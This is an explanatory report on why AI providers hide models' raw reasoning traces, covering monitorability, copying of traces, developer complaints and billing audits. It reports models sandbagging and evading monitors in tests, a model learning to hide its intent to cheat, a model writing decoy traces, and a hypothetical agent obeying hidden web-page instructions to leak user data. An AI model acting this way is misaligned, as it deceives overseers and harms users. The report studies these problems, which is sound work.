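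People disagree about how much this changes. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, compares looping to adding layers. For example, the small model Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, so it works much like a 44-layer model. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* points out that the unwritten reasoning cannot build up without limit over a whole task, but still describes looping as a step toward more opaque models. In reply to the report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had restricted looping in Astra to keep its reasoning legible.

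OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitorability, which is how well a reader of the trace can detect misbehavior, fell substantially compared with earlier models. When OpenAI prevented Astra from writing any reasoning, Astra could still complete a much wider range of tasks than its predecessors, including questions that required an immediate number and so left no room for working in the answer. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks Astra can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought Astra could solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head".

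Customers cannot switch Astra's reasoning off completely, and OpenAI has no current plans to let them. But even with reasoning on, Astra wrote shorter traces than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often left them empty or nearly empty. OpenAI attributes most of the fall in monitorability to this. An empty summary from Astra could therefore accurately reflect an empty trace. The count of reasoning tokens would help a developer recognize such a case, but it would not measure the model's unwritten work, because looping adds no tokens.

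When Astra did write at length, most of the difference from Sol disappeared, but it remained in a few tests. One set of health questions included a patient's opinion, which shifted Astra's answers much as a hint would. The trace often gave a reason that looked independent of that opinion, and even an accurate summary would repeat that reason to the customer. But Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so in this case a customer might learn more from the answer than from a summary of the trace.

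Astra can also change its trace on request. OpenAI gave several models instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about something else. Astra's trace described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, and its answer was correct. A faithful summary of that trace would describe the desk and the mug. The question requires little more than recalling a name, so the example shows that Astra can control its trace but doesn't show that it can hide a long chain of reasoning.

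OpenAI is still investigating why Astra's control over its trace increased, but it is "quite confident" that changes to the model's architecture are not the reason. That statement does not directly address Astra's ability to work without a trace, although OpenAI found that the two rose together.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can conceal reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. If it cannot, then when a task is too difficult for Astra to do without writing out its reasoning, the trace should still contain the essential steps, and a summarizer could report them.

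## The arguments for and against hiding the trace

When OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, it gave three reasons for hiding the raw trace: monitoring, user experience and competitive advantage. It explained only the first in detail. The monitoring argument is a good reason to leave traces untrained and to hide some passages, but it doesn't show that every trace must be hidden. The competition argument applies to whole traces, but later experiments suggest that hiding them gives only partial protection.

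### What the providers say now

OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that hiding the trace had disadvantages, and said it tried to make up for them by teaching o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. By May 2025 its explanation to developers was much shorter. It wrote that users see reasoning only in summarized form "for safety", without saying which danger it meant.

Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse and that omitting them speeds up the response. In its help article on preserved thinking, the company says it encrypts thinking blocks to prevent distillation.

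Google has said less about its motives. It recommends using thought summaries to improve prompts, which is a reason to offer summaries but doesn't explain why it withholds the trace.

### The monitoring argument

OpenAI's argument from 2024 has five steps:

1. A company can watch for misbehavior, such as manipulating the user, by reading the model's trace, if the trace is faithful and legible.
2. This works only if the company does not train the trace to follow its policies or please users.
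3. An untrained trace may contain text that the company would not allow in an answer.
4. The company should not show users such text.
5. The company should therefore hide the trace.

The claim that traces are useful to monitors is well supported. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. Traces also help after something has gone wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that reading the models' chains of thought had helped explain an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

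#### Whether training spoils a trace

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each of the model's attempts. If the grader can read the trace, training may favor traces that look good over candid ones. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI provided the best-known early evidence in 2025. When they penalized a model for revealing in its trace that it intended to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and often kept cheating.

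That pressure was deliberate, but in May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had also applied some by accident, because graders could read the traces during part of the training of several recent models. In GPT-5.4 Thinking's training, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI found the error with a new system that scans training runs for it. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, saw a draft of OpenAI's study of the error and published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

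OpenAI concluded that the error probably did little harm. Access to the trace had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, again with no effect on the monitorability score, but did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it graded traces on purpose. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model, and the properties of the traces that OpenAI checked did not change substantially.

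Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. If a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader marked down only those, about 15 attempts in every million would be marked down. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication mistake.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish while its monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed such evidence at roughly 3%. Outsiders can't settle the question because the amount of training is commercially sensitive.

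The second step of the argument therefore depends on how much pressure is put on the trace. Strong pressure can make it misleading, but OpenAI found no measurable effect from a small, accidental amount.

A developer can hide a trace from customers and still accidentally train against it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function, which scores the model's outputs during training. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's traces near the end of that model's training.

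A trace can also change when no grader reads it. Training that targets only a model's answers can alter its traces, and a model trained on an older model's output may inherit that model's habits. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that these effects matter more than the accidental grading did. GPT-6 Astra's traces became less useful to monitors even though customers never saw them. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says it did not intend Astra to write out its reasoning less often.

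#### Whether every trace must be hidden

The last step of the argument is the weakest. If some passages are unfit for users, a company has a reason to hide those passages, but it needs another reason to hide the rest.

Anthropic accepted most of the argument in 2025 and still showed the trace. It wanted Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be free to think whatever it needed to, so it did not apply its usual character training, which shapes Claude's tone and personality, to the model's reasoning. It warned users that they might find the reasoning detached, misleading or half-baked. It hid only the passages that its redaction classifier flagged, so a company can evidently leave a trace untrained and still let customers read most of it.

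Defenders of full hiding can reply that the classifier will miss some passages. Besides dangerous instructions, OpenAI did not want to show users an "unaligned" chain of thought, which could include a plan to flatter the user or a contemptuous remark about them. A classifier built to detect weapons and malware would let both through. If a provider added categories to catch them, it would be hiding the passages that outside safety researchers most want to read.

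A better reason to hide the whole trace is commercial pressure. Customers who can read the trace may complain that it is cold, long-winded or wrong, and the company may be tempted to train those faults away. Redacting harmful passages would not remove this temptation, because customers could still complain about the harmless ones. But the company can resist it by not letting its graders see the trace, which it has to do anyway if it wants to use the trace for monitoring. It could also show most users a polished summary and give the raw trace to those who ask. Most complaints would then be about the summary, which the company can safely improve.

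Anthropic raised two further concerns in 2025. The first was that attackers might study the visible reasoning to design better jailbreaks. Redaction would not prevent this, because the useful part could be the model's harmless explanation of why it refused. The second, offered "much more speculatively", was that a model might start to hide its thoughts if it learned during training that they would be on display. Anthropic gave no measurements for either. The second concern also applies to traces that only the company reads, since a model could learn about the company's monitors too.

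### The competition argument

Providers can argue that raw traces are valuable training material, that rivals are trying to copy their models, and that hiding the traces makes copying harder. All three claims have some support, but the last has the least.

A student model can learn far more from traces than from final answers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compares the two on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A small Llama model scored 57.7% after training on full traces and 5.2% after training on final answers alone. On MATH, a harder set, the scores were 15.4% and 6.8%.

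#### Anthropic's account of copying

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other models' answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
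| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning in agents, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from industry partners. It did not publish the underlying records. It also called distillation a widely used and legitimate method when companies apply it to their own models. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

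Two of the campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning directly. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces. But MiniMax's campaign, which accounts for about four fifths of the exchanges, targeted coding and tool use. Much of what a student model could learn about those skills is in the code and tool calls, which customers must receive for the product to work.

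Anthropic also makes a public-interest argument that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so they could spread dangerous abilities in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. This argument applies equally to copying from answers and copying from traces. It supports closing fraudulent accounts and detecting suspicious traffic. Anthropic does both, and neither requires hiding the reasoning from legitimate customers.

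#### Reconstructing traces from answers

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested whether a copier needs the hidden trace. Their method, called trace inversion, has three stages:

1. They collected readable traces from an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 and had another model summarize them in the style of OpenAI's summaries. They then trained an inversion model to produce the full trace from the question, the answer and the summary.
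2. They sent 10,000 questions to GPT-5.4 mini, whose traces OpenAI hides. The inversion model wrote a plausible trace for each response.
3. They trained a student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on these synthetic traces together with GPT-5.4 mini's answers.

Collecting the responses cost $173.28. The table shows the student's scores on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and JEEBench, which also covers physics and chemistry. The inversion model used here had learned from R1.

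| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Its answers, with traces reconstructed from answers alone | 71.8% | 41.6% |
| Its answers, with traces reconstructed from answers and summaries | 76.0% | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1's own answers and traces | 72.2% | 43.7% |

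The method helped less than the comparison of 76.0% with 68.4% suggests. Training on answers alone slightly lowered the student's score, so the method's gain over the untrained student was 4.8 percentage points, not 7.6. R1's own traces, which anyone can obtain legally, worked equally well on JEEBench and better on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. There they raised the student's score from 28.9% to 33.2%, while the reconstructed traces left it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues note that R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, so a copier who already had R1 would have gained little from the attack.

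The results with a much weaker source of traces are better evidence of copying. Traces from a small distilled version of R1 lowered the student's JEEBench score to 19.7%. When the researchers instead used those traces only to train the inversion model, and then applied it to GPT-5.4 mini's responses, the student reached 31.6%, so the useful information must have come largely from GPT-5.4 mini.

Zhang and colleagues also used the same weak source to attack R1, so that they could estimate how much hiding the trace protects a model. R1's real traces are public, so the researchers could compare every level of disclosure.

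| What the copier obtains from R1 | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, with reconstructed traces | 66.4% | 29.7% |
| Answers and summaries, with reconstructed traces | 71.8% | 36.3% |
| Answers and real traces | 72.2% | 43.7% |

Replacing the trace with a summary lowered the student model's JEEBench score by 7.4 points, and removing the summary as well lowered it by another 6.6. JEEBench is more informative here than MATH500, on which the student already scored 71.2% before any training.

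Summaries therefore stop the simplest kind of copying, since a student model trained directly on them got much worse. They protect less against a copier who reconstructs the trace, and they improve the reconstruction. Omitting the summary protects the model further, but the answers still reveal a lot. In one of the researchers' examples, GPT-5.4 mini's answer to a vector problem includes the whole derivation, so the inversion model starts with most of the mathematics.

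A synthetic trace doesn't have to match the original to be useful. In the attack on R1, the reconstructions that used summaries were about 81% as long as the real traces and shared only about half their words. Some student models learned more from reconstructed traces than from R1's real ones, possibly because the real ones contain dead ends. In the attack on GPT-5.4 mini, increasing the number of questions from 5,000 to 15,000 raised the student's MATH500 score from 67.0% to 80.8%.

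Other researchers are extending this work to newer models. *TraceForge* (2026) pairs answers from Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6.1 with synthetic traces written in the style of the student's model family. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) presents another way to distill reasoning without the teacher's trace and compares it with trace inversion.

Providers can fairly answer that a defense is worthwhile if it makes copying slower or less effective. Anthropic says its latest restrictions make distillation "more difficult", a more modest aim than preventing it. The benefit is probably greatest for a model well ahead of every open-weight one, because a copier has no free source of equally good traces. The benefit shrinks as open-weight models catch up, but the drawbacks for customers remain.

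### The usability argument

OpenAI listed user experience among its reasons for hiding the trace in 2024 but did not elaborate. The usual argument is that few people read traces, and that long ones clutter the screen and delay the answer. None of the three providers has published figures on how many customers read them, so the claim that few people do is a plausible guess.

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning summaries had a median length of about 592 tokens and that the full traces were typically about four times as long. A typical trace would therefore take up several pages, much of it checking and repetition, and would be of little use to someone who asked for a recipe.

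This is a good reason to hide the trace by default, but a product can do that and still let people open it. Anthropic's `display` setting already works this way for summaries. A further option to return the raw trace would add clutter and delay only for those who chose it.

Some users have a reason to read the whole trace. When Anthropic made Claude's reasoning visible in 2025, it said this would help people understand and check the answers, and perhaps get better ones. It also said its own researchers found the reasoning fascinating to watch. OpenAI tries to put the useful ideas from the trace into the answer, which helps people who want those ideas but not someone who needs to find the step where the model went wrong.

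### The case for openness

Supporters of open traces argue that a provider's monitors will miss some misbehavior, and that outside readers would catch part of what they miss.

The first claim is well supported. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing, and that it could sometimes evade them when OpenAI asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI had instructed the model to evade monitoring in these tests, so the results show that it can do so, not that it tends to. In ordinary use, OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

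It is less clear how much outsiders would add. They could not monitor as much as OpenAI, which now runs automated monitoring on all of Astra's external use that involves tools. But their independence would let them look for problems the company had not thought of and publish results it would rather keep private.

Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's study of the accidental grading shows how outside readers can help and what limits them. Redwood could not judge several important claims in the first draft, and OpenAI added the missing information when asked. OpenAI staff also said that the scenario involving rare power-seeking statements was unlikely, but they could not share their reasons. The reviewer found the study reasonable for a reader who trusts OpenAI and "absolutely not convincing" for one who assumes that the company reports selectively. Access to customers' traces would have let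 outsiders check whether the released models ever made such statements, but it would not have fully resolved these doubts, because the disputed traces came from training.

Showing customers the traces also has practical limits. Each customer would see only the traces of their own requests, so a pattern that appears once in a million traces would emerge only if many people pooled theirs, which can contain passwords and personal information. Like the provider's monitors, outsiders would also depend on the traces being faithful. In 2025, Anthropic considered faithfulness too poor for monitoring to support strong claims about safety. Outsiders could still find useful evidence of misbehavior in the traces, but finding none would not prove that a model was safe.

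### Forms of partial access

Several arrangements fall between showing every trace to everyone and showing none. The simplest is redaction, as in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It mostly solves the problem of hazardous text but does not protect against distillation.

#### Vetted access

A provider could give raw traces only to people it has vetted, such as safety researchers and auditors. A rival would struggle to collect millions of traces through a small, supervised program, and researchers could sign agreements on how to handle dangerous material. OpenAI's brief arrangement with Apollo Research for Astra was one example.

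The drawback is that the provider chooses its own examiners. It could turn away critics or withdraw access after an unwelcome result. A program run by an independent body would reduce this risk. Anthropic previously advertised access through its sales team, which suited business customers better than independent researchers.

#### Delayed release and older models

Traces should become less commercially valuable as rivals catch up. In the GPT-5.4 mini experiment, training the student on R1's freely available traces worked about as well as training it on the reconstructed ones, so a company probably loses little by revealing the traces of a model that open-weight models have matched.

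Anthropic did this for about nine months without presenting it as a policy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept returning its traces for that long after Claude 4 introduced summaries.

Delayed release could also work for individual traces. Customers who store encrypted reasoning blocks already hold their own traces, so a provider could offer to decrypt them after, say, a year. The provider would have to confirm that each request came from the account that produced the block, or anyone with a leaked log could read the traces in it. It would also have to keep its old keys, which conflicts with retiring them to protect blocks in public logs.

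A provider that delayed access to its traces would still have to redact some passages, because dangerous instructions stay dangerous. Access would also come too late to catch a current model misbehaving. Researchers could still learn something about newer models, because companies train some of them partly on the output of older ones.

#### Rewritten traces

A provider could instead rewrite the trace so that people can follow it but a student model learns little from it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* tests this by having a model rewrite the teacher's ordinary traces under instructions optimized to hinder distillation. The Llama student scored 57.7% on GSM8K when trained on the original traces but 8.6% when trained on the rewritten ones, only slightly more than when trained on answers alone. Asking the teacher to write a hard-to-copy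 trace from the start was much less effective.

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) pursues the same idea and explicitly aims to keep the information in the trace. It tests student models of up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on mathematics, programming and science questions.

A rewritten trace could give customers more detail than a summary, but they still wouldn't see the original. They would have to trust the model that rewrites it to keep every doubt and failed attempt, as they now have to trust the summarizer. Zhang and colleagues also point out that someone trying to copy the model can ignore the rewritten trace and reconstruct one from the answers.

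## How developers and users have judged hidden reasoning

Most developers who have written publicly about hidden reasoning dislike it, because they had used raw traces to work out why a model went wrong. Their posts are good evidence of how people used traces, but they don't reliably show how many customers care. In the one experiment covered here that compared traces with summaries, people who read the trace recognized more of the correct answers than people who read the summary, but accepted about as many wrong ones. Customers also pay for reasoning tokens they cannot count, and researchers have broken several proposed methods for checking the billed counts.

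### The Google AI Studio protest

Until May 20, 2025, a developer testing a prompt in AI Studio could read Gemini's raw trace. That day Google replaced it with a summary. The first post in the forum thread *Massive Regression* asked Google to explain the change and received 107 likes. Other developers described what they had lost:

- **Finding misread instructions.** Gemini often began its trace by restating the request. A developer who spotted a misunderstanding there could reword the prompt and try again.
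- **Debugging prompts.** Developers looked for the false assumption behind a bad answer and changed the prompt to prevent it.
- **Checking standing instructions.** One subscriber needed Gemini to follow a long set of custom instructions and had used the trace to confirm that it did. This person canceled the subscription.
- **Getting candid criticism.** The trace sometimes noted that the user was wrong, while the answer stayed polite and avoided the point.
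- **Trimming long conversations.** An experienced user had read the trace to decide which earlier attempts were still useful and which to delete.

One participant, who had stopped reading the new summaries, wrote that they were "often just plain wrong." The complaint is plausible, given the errors researchers later found in Claude and GPT summaries. But the participant could no longer compare the summaries with the traces, so some of the errors may have been in Gemini's reasoning itself.

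A Google employee replied on the first day, confirming the change and asking developers how they used raw thoughts. Staff later conceded that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed to debug prompts and check Gemini's assumptions.

Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, called the value of raw thoughts "clear" and said that bringing them back to AI Studio was "something we can explore". He thought they might become a critical requirement as models did more of their work during reasoning. But he defended summaries in the Gemini app, where he said very few people read the thoughts.

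A product manager for the Gemini API promised early notice of future changes and asked developers to help Google decide how detailed the summaries should be. Neither manager promised to restore the traces.

As a compromise, several developers suggested that Google show raw thoughts in AI Studio and the app but keep summaries in the API, limit the number of raw traces per day, or require identification. They argued that a person typing into a website makes few requests, so Google could easily detect bulk copying. Anthropic's later report of 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggests that detection would be harder than they thought, because a rival can spread its requests over many accounts.

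Google does not appear to have restored raw traces to AI Studio. A year after the protest, its developer guide listed only summaries or no reasoning at all as options. In the forum thread *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a developer using Gemini 3 Pro Preview reported that even the summaries had suddenly disappeared from ordinary responses, though streamed responses still included them.

### Complaints about OpenAI and Claude

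OpenAI had never shown raw traces to its API customers, so their complaints were about missing summaries. The developer who opened the thread about o3 received no summary for more than 90% of the requests that asked for a detailed one. Another developer received one about 25% of the time, and their users sometimes waited minutes looking at a generic loading message.

One developer found a workaround that had a second model write a "fake" summary for the application to display whenever the real one was empty. The second model had no access to OpenAI's hidden trace, so the application's users were reading an invented account of the reasoning.

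#### Claude Code in early 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic began hiding Claude's thinking in the interface of Claude Code. A user who believed Claude's work had become much worse asked Claude to analyze the logs of 6,852 sessions. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) reported that the decline coincided with the disappearance of the thinking.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that the change affected only the display. He said it avoided the delay of generating summaries, which most people did not look at, and that users could turn them back on. He pointed to two other changes in the same period: Claude had begun adjusting how long it reasoned, and Anthropic had lowered the default effort to medium. He also warned that Claude might have wrongly treated missing text in the logs as missing reasoning.

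These other changes make the correlation weak evidence that Anthropic reduced Claude's reasoning in secret. But hiding the reasoning made the dispute harder to settle, since users could not check how Claude was reasoning. It may also have misled Anthropic. The company later found the bug, described earlier, that discarded old reasoning. It said a separate change to how Claude Code displayed thinking had suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so its own testers missed it.

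Some developers had built tools that needed readable reasoning text in the response. One participant in bcherny's thread ran a program that scanned Claude's thinking for warning signs. If Claude called a fix "pragmatic", the program interrupted it and told it to make the correct fix instead.

#### The empty logs of June 2026

In June 2026, a Claude Code user opened the session logs on his computer to read the model's reasoning. He found a signature of about 600 characters but none of the reasoning text. In a blog post titled *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, he warned companies not to promise an audit trail based on these logs.

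Calling Claude Code's visible thinking "not authentic" is harsh, since Anthropic had documented it as a summary. The warning about audit trails is sound, however. A company can record what it sent to the agent, along with the agent's answers and tool use, but its own files do not contain the reasoning behind those actions.

The post *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output* drew well over a hundred comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Its author, posting there as 0o_MrPatrick_o0, explained that he wanted to track whether the model's performance drifted over time and considered a summary too indirect for that.

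### Developers who defended hiding

The most common defense was that raw traces would help rivals copy the model. Commenters in the Hacker News thread argued that companies spend heavily on training their models to reason and would be foolish to give the results away. Some also pointed out that providers had disclosed that they return summaries.

Participants in the Google thread also suspected that the company was trying to prevent copying, but not all accepted this as an excuse. One asked how Google could give developers detailed summaries without giving competitors the same detail.

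Other developers doubted that raw traces were worth much. A commenter on Hacker News said the reasoning of DeepSeek and GLM, another open-weight model, often seemed absurd but then led to the right answer. Someone in bcherny's thread had seen Claude write nonsense and then take the correct action. A reader who interrupts the model at the first strange sentence may therefore stop it from succeeding.

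During the Google protest, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the technology publication VentureBeat that most users could not make sense of the huge volume of raw reasoning text. He said DeepSeek-R1 wrote 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem. He expected summaries to be easier to understand, but questioned how well they reflected what the model had done.

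### How much forum posts can show

People angry about losing a feature are more likely to post in these threads than people who never used it. One participant in the Google thread could not find any developer who called the summaries helpful, but that is to be expected in a protest thread, whatever most customers think. The 107 likes are also hard to interpret without knowing how many people used AI Studio or read the thread.

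The complaints also mix different problems. Many people in the Google thread were unhappy with a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro released two weeks earlier, and some blamed the summaries for worse answers. Kilpatrick said the summaries could not have caused this, because the model still reasoned with its full trace.

The posts are more reliable as descriptions of particular uses. A developer who explains how a trace exposed a misread instruction shows that traces can help find such errors, even if few people use them that way. Google's staff accepted that traces can be useful to developers in this way. But Kilpatrick and Cherny gave no figures for their claim that few people read the reasoning.

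### When hostile text misleads an agent

A commenter in the Hacker News thread was concerned that instructions hidden on a web page (prompt injection) might influence the model's reasoning without leaving any sign in the summary or the answer.

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three hotels. One hotel's web page contains invisible instructions for AI agents to open a web address on an attacker's server, with the user's private details added to the end. The agent follows the instructions, and the server records the details. The agent then finishes the comparison, and the summary reads only, "Compared prices and reviews for three hotels."

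The summary could miss the attack because the instruction never appears in the trace, or because the summarizer omits it as a minor detail. An attacker could also try to mislead the summarizer with hidden text, since the trace may quote the page.

Other commenters replied that the harmful action would still be visible. When a tool runs on the developer's computer, the developer's program can log each call, including the full web address, or block it. This is a good answer for many coding agents, but it doesn't cover tools that run on the provider's servers, such as Gemini's web search. For those, the developer has to rely on whatever record the provider returns.

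Nobody in the thread cited a real attack that a summary had hidden, and one participant said they had never seen a proven case of hijacked reasoning in an American model. The danger is plausible but unproven. Developers can reduce it without seeing the raw trace by restricting which addresses an agent may open and by checking its tool calls rather than its summaries.

### Paying for tokens that customers cannot count

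A participant in the Google thread complained that hiding the trace made it impossible to verify the bill. Customers have no text to check against the reported token count. Hidden reasoning often makes up most of the bill. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives a sample call in which the model used 2,624 reasoning tokens and 326 answer tokens, so the customer could see only 11% of the output.

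A summary does not solve this. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of leading reasoning models at tens of dollars per million tokens. The example below assumes a price of $30 per million tokens, a 10,000-token trace and a 2,000-token summary. The provider bills for the trace and the answer, but not for the summary.

| Text | Tokens | Charge | Can the customer count it? |
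|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 10,000 | $0.30 | No |
| Summary | 2,000 | None | Yes |
| Answer | 500 | $0.015 | Yes |

The request costs $0.315 in total, and the customer cannot check 95% of that charge. If the provider reported 12,000 reasoning tokens instead of 10,000, the bill would rise by $0.06, but the summary and answer would look the same. A company making 10,000 such requests a day would overpay by $600.

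Even when the token count is honest, costs can be hard to predict. *Token Budgets* (2026) reports that hidden reasoning can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible output. A program that sets money aside before each request must therefore reserve far more than it usually needs. If the user cancels a streamed response before it finishes, the final token count may never arrive. Customers also can't tell whether the model used its tokens for useful work or got stuck in a loop, which one commenter reported seeing with Gemini.

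The studies below test whether a dishonest provider could overcharge customers and whether the customers would find out. None of them shows that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has overcharged anyone.

#### How one audit works

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, proposed a way to audit hidden tokens without publishing the trace. A trusted outside auditor carries it out with the provider's help:

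1. The provider divides the trace into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It uses a model chosen by the auditor to turn each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Together, a token's embedding and its block's embedding form that token's fingerprint.
2. The provider computes a hash of each fingerprint, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left. This is called the root, and the provider gives it to the auditor.
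3. The customer picks some blocks at random, and the auditor asks for the fingerprints of some of their tokens. The auditor uses these to recompute the root. If the result differs, the provider has changed something since it submitted the root.
4. Two small neural networks check whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. This is meant to detect padding.

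With four tokens, the root would be:

> root = hash(hash(h₁, h₂), hash(h₃, h₄))

Here h₁ is the hash of the first token's fingerprint, and so on. The auditor needs only that fingerprint, h₂ and the combined hash of the other two to confirm that the first token belongs to the trace, without seeing the rest.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on DeepSeek-R1 traces to which they had added fake tokens. It detected up to 94.7% of padded traces when fake tokens outnumbered real ones three to one, but only 40.1% when 10% of the tokens were fake. A provider that padded its traces slightly would therefore often escape detection in a single audit, though repeated audits might expose it.

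The audit also carries some risk for honest providers. The network that compares blocks with answers misjudged about 12% of genuine samples, partly because real reasoning includes dead ends that have little to do with the answer. The full audit gives a provider several chances to pass, but each extra check exposes more of the trace. If an honest provider still failed, it would have to show the customer the original text. The method also needs the provider's cooperation, which a dishonest provider has little reason to give.

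#### How a provider could cheat the audit

Hoque and colleagues found a simple way to defeat CoIn. A provider could copy its genuine trace several times and submit the copies as additional reasoning. The audit accepted the copies because each was relevant to the answer. This raised the reported token count by an average of 1,469%, turning a correct $100 charge into about $1,569. Rejecting identical blocks helped only partly, because adding a few tokens to make each copy unique still allowed the researchers to raise the count by 687%.

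The hashes prove that the provider has not changed its submission, but not that the model wrote the submitted text while answering the question.

The researchers also defeated PALACE, the method from *Predictive Auditing* that estimates the length of the hidden trace from the question and answer. Adding the word "boxed" to the end of an answer raised the estimate by an average of 82 tokens. A provider could then bill for those extra tokens without arousing suspicion.

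Publishing the raw trace would not completely stop providers from overstating token counts either. The same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way, and a provider could claim a division that produces more tokens. Hoque and colleagues overstated the count by 50.85% without being detected by a third audit, which let the user see the whole trace. Readable traces would still prevent the largest frauds, since a customer would notice a trace repeated fifteen times.

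#### Newer approaches

Stronger methods tie the bill to the computation. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the customer's program, the provider and any company between them sign records of each request. An auditor then matches every request to exactly one charge. To make the token count verifiable, the provider either runs the model in protected hardware that signs a record of what it ran or supplies a cryptographic proof.

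The system rejected all 1,600 attack attempts in the researchers' tests and added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request. However, that speed test used signed receipts, which only make a permanent record of what the provider claimed. Proving the count takes longer, so Du and colleagues let providers wait until someone requests an audit. Customers can't adopt the system alone, because the provider must create the records it uses.

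Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, developed a test that doesn't need the seller's cooperation but applies only to visible text. It is designed to detect whether a seller has secretly instructed a model to write longer answers. The customer asks each question twice, once normally and once with an added instruction that encourages a longer answer. The added instruction makes less difference if the seller has already lengthened the answers.

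The test flagged 7 of 15 outside services that sell access to GPT models. This is weak evidence of cheating, because six of the seven scored exactly at the threshold and newer models may respond differently to the added instruction. All seven advertised GPT-5.4 or later, and the test flagged none of the four services advertising the older GPT-4o mini. Chen and colleagues say the results do not prove deliberate manipulation.

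### Do visible traces help people find errors?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether traces and summaries help people judge an AI's answers. They gave each of 125 high school graduates eight difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers, and the other four groups also saw an explanation. GPT-4o mini wrote the summaries.

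| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. The table only partly supports this. People who read the trace accepted almost the same share of wrong answers as people who saw the answer alone, but they accepted more correct ones, so their judgments were more accurate overall.

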